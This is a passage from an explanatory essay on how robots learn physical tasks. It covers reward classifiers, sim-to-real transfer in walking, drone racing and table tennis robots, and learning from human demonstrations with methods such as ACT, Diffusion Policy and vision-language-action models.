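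Training makes this worse because it strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. If the classifier mistakes a cable lying across the clip for a cable inside it, the policy will learn to lay the cable across the clip. Unlike card luck in poker, this error doesn't average out, so further practice reinforces it.

SERL's remedy, a method called VICE, keeps retraining the classifier during practice. It adds every situation the policy reaches to the classifier's examples of failure, while the human examples of success stay as they were. If a kind of picture makes up a share a of the success examples and a share b of the policy's visits, the best the classifier can do, with equal numbers of each, is to answer

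p = a / (a + b)

A picture that the classifier wrongly scored as a success never appears among the success examples, so a is 0 and its reward drops sharply. Real successes appear in both groups, and if they are equally common in each, p is ½, which is still far above 0.

HIL-SERL relies more on people, who collect extra examples of whatever the classifier gets wrong. Even when the classifier is correct, the program starts to overestimate how good earlier positions were if the operator regularly takes over and finishes the task. Those positions led to success only with human help, so Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that end in success.

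Longer tasks are harder to monitor. *Foresight* (June 2026) examines how to detect failures in tasks such as picking up three toys. That task took about 1,700 steps, and the policy completed it in 48% of 44 attempts. Judging the scene also matters for robots that don't learn by physical trial. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot ran programs developed in a simulated copy of each scene and succeeded in 62 of 80 real attempts. Ten of the 18 failures came from errors in perception or in moving from one step to the next.

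The policies tested in *Foresight* (2026) produced many failures for a detector to catch. One policy succeeded in only 8% of its attempts at a precise task with a Lego brick.

### Learning to undo the task

SERL trained two policies at the same time for its object-moving robot. The forward policy learned to carry the object from the right-hand bin to the left, and the backward policy learned to carry it back. Each had its own classifier and reward. When one policy succeeded, it left the object where the other needed to start, so the robot could continue without a person resetting the scene.

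This works when the robot can undo the task about as easily as do it. For most other tasks, researchers relied on scripts or people to reset the scene, or set up the task so that it was easy to reset. HIL-SERL counted a memory card as inserted when it was fully in the slot but not yet locked, so that the robot could pull it out again. Wu and colleagues tied a soft object to one arm's gripper with string to keep the object from getting stuck in corners, and the arm learned to pull it out by the string. Luo and colleagues still called rewards and resets an open problem in their paper on SERL.

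### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the human effort required. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AutoSERL, which starts from one demonstration instead of 20 and needs no corrections. On four tasks, including inserting a plug and hanging up a coat hanger, it succeeded more often than SERL after the same training time. In this comparison, the objects started in the same position on every attempt, which makes the tasks easier.

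Other teams still found human help valuable. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results on four tasks, including sweeping rubbish off a desk and moving a bowl. Without extra help, the robots succeeded in 90% of attempts at sweeping and 80% at moving the bowl. When people guided the exploration, they reached 100% on all four tasks. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and a policy with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Increasing the number of robots from two to eight reduced the attempts each robot needed, which saves calendar time.

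People also stayed involved in training for harder tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) includes long tasks with soft objects, and its training still begins with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections. Other work, including *RL-100* (2025), uses trials to improve policies first learned from demonstrations.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises the methods that followed SERL and HIL-SERL for learning each task as a single piece and for not dealing explicitly with changes in what the robot sees. One of DayDreamer's arms, which had trained after sunset, shows the effect such changes can have. Its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across the bins in the morning, and it needed about five hours of further practice to recover.

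### Checking or repetition?

Time, wear and most of the safety risk come from repeating the task, however easy each result is to judge. Detecting success is a verification problem. Resets and supervision involve both repetition and verification, since a learned reset needs a second classifier to judge whether it worked, and an operator must judge that the robot is stuck before taking over.

For a single fixed task, repeated practice seems to have taken more time than setting up a way to check success. HIL-SERL typically spent five minutes collecting examples for a classifier, equal to 3% to 8% of its one to two and a half hours of training. SERL scored the circuit-board task from the position of the hand and the cable task with a learned classifier, yet the cable task took only 11 minutes longer. These two tasks differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but QT-Opt also reached a 96%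 success rate with a check that sometimes missed successful grasps.

The best evidence is an experiment in which the HIL-SERL team removed the human help. On three tasks, a version with no demonstrations or corrections never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The full system reached 100% on all three. As in Montezuma's Revenge, being able to recognise success did not help a program that never succeeded.

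This evidence is biased towards tasks that are easy to check. Researchers chose tasks whose result is visible in a picture, such as putting a card in a slot or a cable in a clip, and trained each classifier for one task in one setting. A robot tidying different homes would need checks that work with unfamiliar rooms and objects, and none of these experiments measured how much effort it would take to develop them.

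## Robots trained in simulation

Training in a simulator avoids most of the drawbacks of physical practice, because software can run thousands of copies of a robot at once and a simulated fall breaks nothing. If AI mastered games early because they came with simulators, it should have mastered easily simulated physical tasks soon afterward and other physical tasks later.

The record broadly fits this prediction. Between 2019 and 2022, robots that had practised in simulators hiked a mountain trail and beat champion drone pilots. A robot hand that learned in a similar way solved a Rubik's cube in 2019 but failed at most hard scrambles. These tasks also differ in how easily software can score them and how much the surroundings vary, so simulation may not fully explain the results.

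### Closing the gap between simulator and robot

AlphaZero trained under the same rules it later played by, but a robot's simulator only approximates the world. Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy learned in simulation on a physical robot. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone this way. The gap between simulation and reality arose mainly because the real drone moved differently from the simulated one and could estimate its own position only roughly. Reinforcement learning can magnify such errors because it also strengthens movements that work only in the simulator.

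The commonest remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings from trial to trial. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all the settings:

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one random draw of settings such as friction, weight and lighting, R is the reward the policy earns under those settings, and E is the average over many draws.

Suppose a gripper holds a 500-gram mug between two fingers. The mug weighs 4.9 newtons, and friction can support at most 2μF, where F is the force of each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. Each finger must press with at least 4.9/(2μ) newtons, which is 3.1 if μ is 0.8 and 6.1 if μ is 0.4. A policy trained only at 0.8 might settle on 4 newtons and drop a real mug with a slippery glaze. If μ varies evenly between 0.4 and 1 during training, 4 newtons fails in about a third of trials, so the policy learns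 to press harder. However, the firmer grip could crush a paper cup.

A second remedy makes the simulator itself more accurate. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes using recordings of the real robot to choose the simulator's settings. In its simplest form, this means choosing the settings e that minimise

Σ ‖x_real − x_sim(e)‖²

where x_real is the robot's recorded movement at each moment and x_sim(e) the movement that the simulator predicts. This works when the simulator has the right equations and only the numbers are wrong. Where the equations are wrong too, researchers can train a network on the recordings to fill in what they miss.

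Teacher–student training lets a robot benefit from information that is available only in the simulator. In the Stanford slides' example of walking, a teacher policy learns by trial and error with access to nearly everything in the simulator, including the terrain, the friction and which feet are touching the ground. A student policy then learns to match the teacher using only the robot's own recent sensor readings. This works because the readings contain indirect evidence of the hidden information. For instance, if a foot slides, the leg moves further than the motor command should have taken it. A related method gives the hidden information only to the network that estimates future reward, as DeepMind did by including the opponent's side of the map in the input to AlphaStar's value network.

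### Walking

ANYmal is a four-legged robot of about 30 kg, developed at ETH Zurich. Its motors drive the joints through gears and springs, so the force at a joint lags behind the command and depends on how the joint has just been moving. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues found this hard to describe with equations (*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, 2019), so they recorded the real joints for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict the force from recent joint positions and speeds. With this network inside the simulator, a walking policy trained in about four hours on a desktop computer. The physical robot then ran at 1.5 metres a second, 25% faster than its previous record.

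Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) added teacher–student training in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. Their student policy used only sensors for the robot's joints and body motion, without cameras. It trained on rigid simulated hills and steps, yet the robot walked through mud, snow and running water. A team also used the policy in an underground contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where the robot completed four one-hour missions without a fall.

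A robot that walks by feel has to bump into a step before it can react. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the policy a height map of the ground from the robot's depth sensors. These maps can be wrong because tall grass looks solid and deep snow hides the ground. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulated maps, and the policy learned to rely on the feel of the ground when it didn't match the map. The ANYmal robot then completed a 2.2 km mountain hike, with 120 metres of climbing, in about the time that hiking guides recommend.

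Engineers had built walking robots with hand-designed controllers for decades before learning made them faster and much harder to trip. No rulebook defines a good step, so the researchers wrote a reward by hand that favored keeping to the commanded speed and penalized wasted energy and jerky movement. By Wei's standard of objective truth, walking is harder to check than a Rubik's cube, because anyone can see whether a cube is solved.

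### Racing drones against champions

Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a drone that races through a series of square gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The policy learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, mainly from a reward for progress:

r = λ (d_before − d_after)

Here d is the distance to the next gate and λ is a constant. If the drone starts 10 metres from a gate and reaches it, the rewards add up to 10λ whatever route it takes, because flying a metre away from the gate subtracts as much reward as flying a metre closer adds. The drone therefore gets frequent reward but gains nothing by circling. It also gets a smaller reward for keeping the next gate in view, which helps it estimate its position.

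A policy trained in the uncorrected simulator performed poorly on the real drone. The researchers flew the drone round the track while external cameras measured its exact position, then compared the measurements with what the drone had sensed and how the simulator expected it to move. They built one model of the sensing errors and another of the motion errors, added both to the simulator and trained the policy further. The sensing errors were partly random, so the sensing model produced a different plausible error on each simulated lap. The motion errors were largely repeatable, so the motion model predicted a fixed correction.

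In June 2022 Swift raced three champions on a 75-metre track that they had practised on for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An equally good competitor would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the win total alone doesn't show that Swift was better. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's, which is further evidence of champion-level speed.

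Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. It also had a motion sensor, while the pilots had only video, but the pilots' cameras sent four times as many pictures a second. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the other drone, whose position it did not take into account. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes, because it relies on the track looking as it did in training. Swift had mastered one track under fixed conditions, while a human champion can race on an unfamiliar track in the evening.

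### Table tennis, tennis and badminton

Table tennis adds a hard contact and a human opponent. Sony's robot arm Ace learned its control "entirely in simulation", according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026 it faced eight players with current or recent world rankings and beat seven of them at least once. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins over Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth among women, and Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th.

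Ace did less well against men. It lost to one whose best ranking was 296th, won a third of its matches against another, and won half against one more. Five of the nine sessions had no outside umpires. Nearly all the players were meeting Ace for the first time, so the results don't show how it would do against a professional who had studied it. Hirano guessed that it could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men.

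Sony reports that its engineers also used match data to correct the simulator's models of the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. They added shots from matches to the training set because professionals hit balls that the earlier simulator never produced. At first they simulated only one way of tossing the ball for a serve, and many serves that worked in simulation failed on the robot. Far fewer failed once they varied the toss, a small-scale form of domain randomisation. Professionals still put far more spin on the ball than Ace does.

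Humanoid robots are further behind, since they have to keep their balance while hitting. In *PACE* (2025), a humanoid touched 29 of 31 table tennis balls from a serving machine and returned 19. The paper attributes the shortfall partly to differences between the simulated and real ankles, because a small error at the ankle becomes a large one at the racket. *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports success in 90% of forehand lifts and 70% of backhand lifts. The real robot took quick shuffling steps that the simulated one didn't need. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), the real robot aimed so much less accurately than the simulated one that the researchers counted any ball landing in the opponent's court as a success.

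By September 2026, a humanoid had returned 89.4% of shots in badminton rallies with a person, with a longest run of 23. *Humanoid Badminton* (2026) reports that external cameras tracked the shuttlecock and the robot in that test, and that the court had no net. Ace also depends on cameras around the table. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 used ten external cameras. External cameras hide part of the gap between simulation and reality, because they give robots position data almost as clean as a simulator's.

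Learned models of motors have been extended to machines much harder to describe than ANYmal, such as an arm driven by artificial muscles. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a policy trained only in simulation played as well with real balls as an earlier policy that had trained on the physical arm with only virtual balls.

### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

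In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI describes a five-fingered hand that turned the faces of a cube without putting it down. A standard algorithm chose which face to turn, so the policy only had to learn the handling. The policy was trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation.

OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation, which started training with one fixed set of conditions and widened the range of a setting, such as the cube's size or friction, whenever the policy did well. The policy therefore kept training in conditions slightly harder than those it had mastered, much as the Generals.io program trained with bases increasingly far apart. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges made about two moves on the real hand before failing. The best policy trained with automatic ranges averaged about 27, though it had also trained for much longer.

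That policy succeeded in six of ten attempts at scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo, and in two of ten at the hardest, which take 26. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the hardest scrambles could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If every turn were equally risky, a 20% chance of finishing 26 turns would mean that each turn succeeded 94% of the time. Long manipulation tasks need each step to be far more reliable than that. The best version used a cube with built-in sensors that reported each face's angle, and a version that relied on cameras did worse.

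Contact explains much of the difficulty. A walking robot touches the ground with a few hard feet, and if a foot is a millimetre too low, it lands a few milliseconds early and the next step can correct for it. A hand touches a cube in many places that keep changing, and an error of a millimetre can make a fingertip miss. Friction also depends on wear, dust and how far the rubber fingertip deforms. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid bowl, but a towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and the simulator also has to work out where the cloth touches itself.

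### FetchMan and 150,000 simulated scenes

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using two cameras and no real-world data. They generated about 150,000 indoor scenes with varied furniture, textures and lighting. In each scene, a hand-written program that knew every object's exact position performed the task. This produced about 650 hours of demonstrations with only about 40 hours of computing on a graphics processor.

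A policy trained to copy these demonstrations succeeded in 40% of simulated tests after 5,000 demonstrations and 67% after 50,000, but did no better after 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues explain that the program moved through fixed phases (reach, descend, close, lift) and used information that the policy couldn't see to decide when to change phase. The policy often closed its gripper too early, when the bowl was near but still out of reach.

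They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for lifting the bowl and 0 otherwise. The simulator restored the same starting state eight times, the policy made eight attempts that differed only in random variations of its actions, and each attempt received the score

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is its reward and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If six attempts succeed, μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so successes score +0.58 and failures −1.73. Training made the actions behind positive scores more likely. Groups in which all eight attempts had the same result taught nothing, so the researchers dropped them. This comparison depends on exact resets, which a real kitchen doesn't allow.

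This raised success in simulation from 67% to 83%. In real places the robot had never seen, success rose from 17 of 30 attempts to 22 of 30. With so few attempts, the real-world gain could be chance, but the gain in simulation, measured over 100 tests, is less likely to be. The simulated figures may be slightly high, because they are for the version of each policy that scored best on those same tests.

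The same training did not help the policy that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations. Rayyan and colleagues say that a weak policy usually fails all eight attempts, which leaves too few groups with both successes and failures. But at a success rate of 40%, about 98% of groups would be mixed if every scene were equally hard. So their explanation holds only if the weak policy failed almost every time in some scenes and succeeded almost every time in others.

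### Will better simulators be enough?

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot learning will follow the same path as language models, which first learned by imitation and then improved through reinforcement learning. Robots trained only by imitation remain unreliable, and people cannot correct them by hand for every new task. He proposes rebuilding real scenes in a traditional physics simulator, training there and then returning to the real robot. FetchMan supports the case for training in simulation, since practice in a simulator improved a policy that more demonstrations no longer helped.

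The comparison with language models is weaker when it comes to the simulator itself. A model that practises mathematics works with text both in training and in use, but a robot trained in simulation has to work in the real world. FetchMan's tests show how far simulated results can differ from real ones. With a different network processing the camera images, the policy still succeeded in 42% of simulated tests but in none of ten real ones.

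Others doubt that engineers can build good enough simulators by hand. The essay *Learned sims* predicts that traditional simulators will reach a limit, as hand-designed computer vision did before deep learning, and that simulators will have to learn from data. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) makes a similar case for the company's learned world model. In its example, two robot arms pack a box using the same recorded movements in the model and in reality, and the results match closely. World Labs sells this technology and chose the example, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* describes policies that were trained only on data from a learned simulator and kept working when people disturbed the real robot. Learned simulators still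 need recordings of real interaction, so they reduce the need for physical data but don't remove it.

Sergey Levine, who led Google's grasping experiments, was sceptical of training robots in simulation. The title of his 2023 interview with Imbue includes the phrase "doomed to succeed", an old joke among roboticists about how easy it is to make something work in a simulator. Results since then have been better than the joke suggests, but Swift and Ace both needed real measurements to correct their simulators. Swift's builders could collect them on one track and Ace's at one table. Nobody has shown that the same method works for every kitchen a household robot might enter.

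### What separates walking and racing from handling objects

Ease of scoring explains little of why robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects. A simulator can check exactly whether a robot has lifted a bowl or solved a cube, while the reward for walking is a hand-made compromise. The quality of the simulation explains more, as the contact problems of the Rubik's cube hand show. But in FetchMan's tests of grasping alone, with the robot already standing next to the bowl, success was 79% in simulation and 77% on the real robot. The simulator was therefore good enough for a rigid bowl, and most of the failures were already present in simulation.

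Variety lowers a robot's success rate even when the physics stays the same. FetchMan's success rate in simulation fell from 83% with bowls to 62% with many kinds of object. Rayyan and colleagues cite a similar result for MolmoBot, a table-top system that succeeded with 100% of bowls but only 66.8% of varied objects. Swift avoided variety by racing on one track. ANYmal walked on varied ground outdoors, but the ground acts on a walking robot only through its feet, so fairly simple simulated terrain prepared it for mud and snow. A robot that handles objects, however, has to recognise each one and find a place to hold it.

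Even exact scoring, a good simulator and an unchanging scene may not be enough for a robot to learn a task. Simulated piano playing has all three, because the instrument stays the same and the sheet music determines which keys are right. Yet *From Simulation to Reality* reports that simulated robot hands learned two-handed playing only with the help of fingerings marked by experts, because the reward identified wrong notes but not which finger to use.

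## Robots that learn from human demonstrations

The simulated piano players needed an expert's fingerings because their reward gave them too little guidance. Most recent research on robots that handle objects relies on people even more, and begins with recordings of a person doing the whole task. A robot that copies a recording needs no reward and doesn't have to find a solution by chance.

OpenAI's withdrawal from robotics shows why researchers turned to recorded demonstrations. In October 2020, a year after its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, OpenAI ended its robotics research. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said in a 2021 podcast that OpenAI's methods made great progress where data was plentiful, but that a lack of data had held robotics back. He still believed in the team's approach, but thought that training first on large existing datasets would make AI more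 capable with far fewer resources. OpenAI could always tell whether the hand had solved the cube, so the obstacle he described had little to do with verifying success.

### Copying recorded actions

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot, often by moving a second arm that the robot's arm follows. A computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands many times a second. Behaviour cloning then trains a policy π to reproduce the commands, by making this sum as small as possible:

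Σ ‖a − π(o)‖²

Here o is what the robot observed at one moment and a is what the person did. A 17-second demonstration, recorded 30 times a second, gives about 510 examples, each with its own correct answer. If the robot practised for the same 17 seconds and was rewarded only at the end, it would get one score for the whole attempt. AlphaFold 2 had a similar advantage because it learned from measured structures instead of scores.

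Copying also avoids the problem of exploration. In the HIL-SERL experiments, robots that started without demonstrations never completed the task, so they never received a reward to learn from. A recording of a successful attempt contains a sequence of movements that random practice would almost never find.

### Why small errors grow

A cloned policy is trained only on situations that its demonstrators got into, and skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes. If the robot's gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera shows a scene that is missing from the recordings. The policy is then more likely to choose a bad action, which takes the robot further from the situations in the recordings.

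Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations like those in the demonstrations, that a task has T steps, and that each step spent off course costs at most 1. Then the expected cost J satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

T appears twice because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

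A robot that acts ten times a second takes 200 steps in a 20-second task, so T is 200. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 0.001 × 200² = 40 lost steps. Doubling the task to 40 seconds quadruples the limit to 160. Real losses can be smaller. If every mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, the robot loses about 19 steps on average in the short task and 70 in the long one. It finishes without a mistake 82% of the time in the short task and 67% in the long one.

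In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed DAgger. The robot runs its own policy, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and training adds those examples to the original ones. If the robot can recover from mistakes, the number of steps lost then grows in proportion to uεT, where u is the number of steps lost to one mistake when the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 5, the 20-second task loses about 1 step, and doubling its length only doubles the loss.

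On real robots, a person usually takes over the controls when something goes wrong, as in HIL-SERL, and the recording shows how to recover. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, point out that this works less well in practice than in theory, because taking over disrupts the movement, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

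### Predicting many actions at once

Another remedy is to make fewer decisions. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ALOHA, a rig costing under $20,000 in which a person moves two small arms and two larger arms copy them. They also introduced a policy for it, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which predicts a chunk of future actions from one observation of the scene. With chunks of 50, the robot would make four decisions instead of 200 in the 200-step task above.

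Predicting a chunk of actions is harder than predicting one, and the robot reacts more slowly to surprises during a chunk. But in simulated tests, the average success rate was 1% when the policy predicted one action at a time and 44% when it predicted chunks of 100. With 50 demonstrations per task, about ten minutes of recording, the real robot succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on four of six tasks, including slotting a battery into a remote control.

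Demonstrators also disagree with one another. Suppose half steer 10 cm to the left of a cup and half steer 10 cm to the right. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which steers straight into the cup. Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by producing actions the way image generators produce pictures. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a plausible sequence of actions remains.

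A related method, flow matching, is easier to follow with numbers. Training mixes a recorded action a with a random number ω:

x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

If the recorded action a is 10, the random number ω is −2 and the weight η is 0.25, the mixture x = ηa + (1 − η)ω is 1. The network takes x, η and the camera images as input and learns to predict a − ω, which here is 12. To act, the robot draws a new random number and adds the predicted difference in small steps. Starting from −2, for example, ten steps of 1.2 lead to 10. When the recordings contain both routes round the cup, some starting numbers lead to the left route and others to the right, so the robot commits to one side.

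### Adding language and pictures from the web

ACT and Diffusion Policy usually learn one task from one set of recordings, while a vision-language-action model is meant to do many tasks. It starts as a network that has learned to connect pictures and text, mostly from the web, and is then trained on robot recordings to output movements. A person can tell the robot what to do by typing an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".

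Google's RT-1 (2022) learned to follow more than 700 instructions from about 130,000 demonstrations, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. Its successor, RT-2 (2023), started from a model trained on web data and represented the robot's actions as strings of text. Physical Intelligence trained π0 (2024) on about 10,000 hours of robot data and used flow matching to generate movements. The training data for its π0.5 (2025) included about 400 hours from mobile robots in around 100 homes, with the rest coming from other robots and the web.

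| Model | Robot data | Result outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 130,000 episodes | 76% success on instructions it had not practised |
| RT-2 | Largely the same, plus web data | 62% in unfamiliar scenarios, against 32% for RT-1 |
| π0.5 | About 400 hours from homes, plus other robots and web data | Tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training |
| π∗0.6 | Tens of thousands of hours, plus practice on each task | Folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption |

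The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ, and two hours in one home can show what a robot is able to do but not how often it succeeds. Web data did help, since RT-2 had little new robot data but nearly doubled RT-1's success in unfamiliar scenarios.

The newest models in the table are large. π∗0.6 combines a general vision-language network of 4 billion parameters with a network of 860 million parameters that only produces movements, 50 times a second. The larger network also writes out the next small step, such as picking up the coffee cup, and the smaller one bases its movements on that text.

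Physical Intelligence followed it in April 2026 with π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present as a steerable general-purpose model that shows abilities it was not directly trained for. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists competitors from the same year, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, Nvidia's GR00T 1.7 and Generalist AI's GEN-1.5.

### Four methods on a cheap arm

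Developers usually test their own models on their own tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and SmolVLA (a compact vision-language-action model) on the same recordings and ran each on the same robot arm, whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. The study includes 1,340 scored attempts, counting side experiments. The table gives successes in the main tests.

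| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

Earlier training on other robots gave π0.5 a large advantage when demonstrations were scarce, but with 100 demonstrations ACT, which learned the task from scratch, did at least as well. With 12 demonstrations, ACT closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50 it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it delivered nearly every ball. With 25 or more, π0.5 reached the ball almost every time and mostly failed at holding it.

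Cowling cautions that the flat parts of the table may not be limits. Every model trained for a fixed number of steps, so π0.5 saw each moment of the 200 demonstrations only about twice. The study also covers one task, one arm and one operator, and testing took place in dimmer light than recording. Repeated tests of the same model differed by an average of 2 successes in 10.

The method used to adapt the pretrained model mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first trained π0.5 with a memory-saving recipe that changed only 0.07% of its parameters, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When Cowling instead trained the whole part of the model that produces movements, it succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts, as shown in the table.

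Two of the methods also copied the operator's hesitation. Each recording began with an idle stretch, typically 2.8 seconds, before the person moved. Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle stretch, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The table shows that version. SmolVLA, which learned from the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200. Both methods predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so matching the recordings in the opening frames meant staying still. That can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 predicts about as far ahead (50 steps) and always started. A reward for delivering the ball would have counted every frozen attempt as a failure, but the cloning objective did not penalise standing still in those frames.

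### What demonstrations cost

The 200 demonstrations last 57 minutes in total, but testing took much longer. With up to 30 seconds for each attempt and 20 seconds to put the balls back, the 1,340 attempts took up to 18.6 hours, spread over 17 days. Imitation removed the need for a check during training, but someone still had to check whether the trained robots worked. Even for a task with just a ball and a basket, the recordings did not match the operator's score sheet in 27 attempts, or 2%.

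Collecting demonstrations takes far more work if the robot should work everywhere. Google's 13 robots each produced about 20 episodes per calendar day for RT-1. *ActionCodec2* (2026) lists a Xiaomi model from July 2026 built on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. If people steered robots for all of those hours, the work would take one person more than 50 years at 2,000 hours a year. Varying the demonstrations adds to the work. Cowling cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of different places and objects in the recordings matters more for generalisation than the number of demonstrations in each.

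According to *RL-100*, teleoperation involves delays in perception and control and favours slow, cautious movements, which the policy then copies from the recordings.

Researchers are trying to replace teleoperation in several ways, the simplest of which is to record demonstrations without the robot. In 2024 Chi and colleagues introduced the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. People can carry it into any kitchen, and in the researchers' tests they recorded demonstrations over three times as fast as by teleoperation. Gloves that track the fingers do a similar job for robot hands. The movements still have to suit the robot, because a person can reach round a shelf in ways that its arm can't.

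Video of people working with their own hands would be far more plentiful than recordings of people operating robots. *HuGe* (2026) trains models for humanoid robots with first-person recordings from wearable cameras. But video contains no robot commands, so software has to estimate how the hands moved, and the video doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed. A robot with a two-fingered gripper also has to find another way to do what five fingers did.

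Planning programs can also produce demonstrations without people, as FetchMan's hand-written program did in simulation.

### Practice on top of demonstrations

FetchMan's policy learned first by imitation, then by practice in simulation, and the same order is now common on real robots. Demonstrations give the robot some successes to reinforce, and practice can improve on what was demonstrated.

Amin and colleagues used a method called RECAP to improve π∗0.6, a version of Physical Intelligence's model that accepts feedback. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and a human rater marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to estimate how much longer the task will take. Every step costs 1 point, a failure costs a large number of points, and so a state from which success is 400 steps away has a value V of −400. The advantage of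 an action is

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value is −400 now and −330 after 50 steps (one second). The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the value had risen to only −380, the advantage would be −30.

A single pass-or-fail mark for each attempt thus provides feedback on every second of it, much as AlphaZero's value network used the results of whole games to evaluate individual positions. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as such, and at run time it receives the "good" label. During training on each task, the threshold for "good" was usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualified. Human corrections always counted as good.

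Four robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items they folded per hour rose by half over both rounds. Robots assembling cardboard boxes made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with corrections in each round. Their output fell at first, then doubled after the second round. On espresso making and a harder laundry task, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. In a test that required a shirt's collar to face up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts.

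Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own model, with one type of two-armed robot. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to mark the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes intervene.

RL-100 started with a smaller diffusion policy for each task, trained on demonstrations. The robot then collected attempts, and training made the better actions more likely, using the same kind of clipped update as OpenAI Five. A diffusion policy produces each action in several denoising steps, so the update treated each step as a small decision and gave all of them credit for the result. A check on the stored data blocked updates that did not appear to improve the policy. A short final stage of live practice removed the remaining failures.

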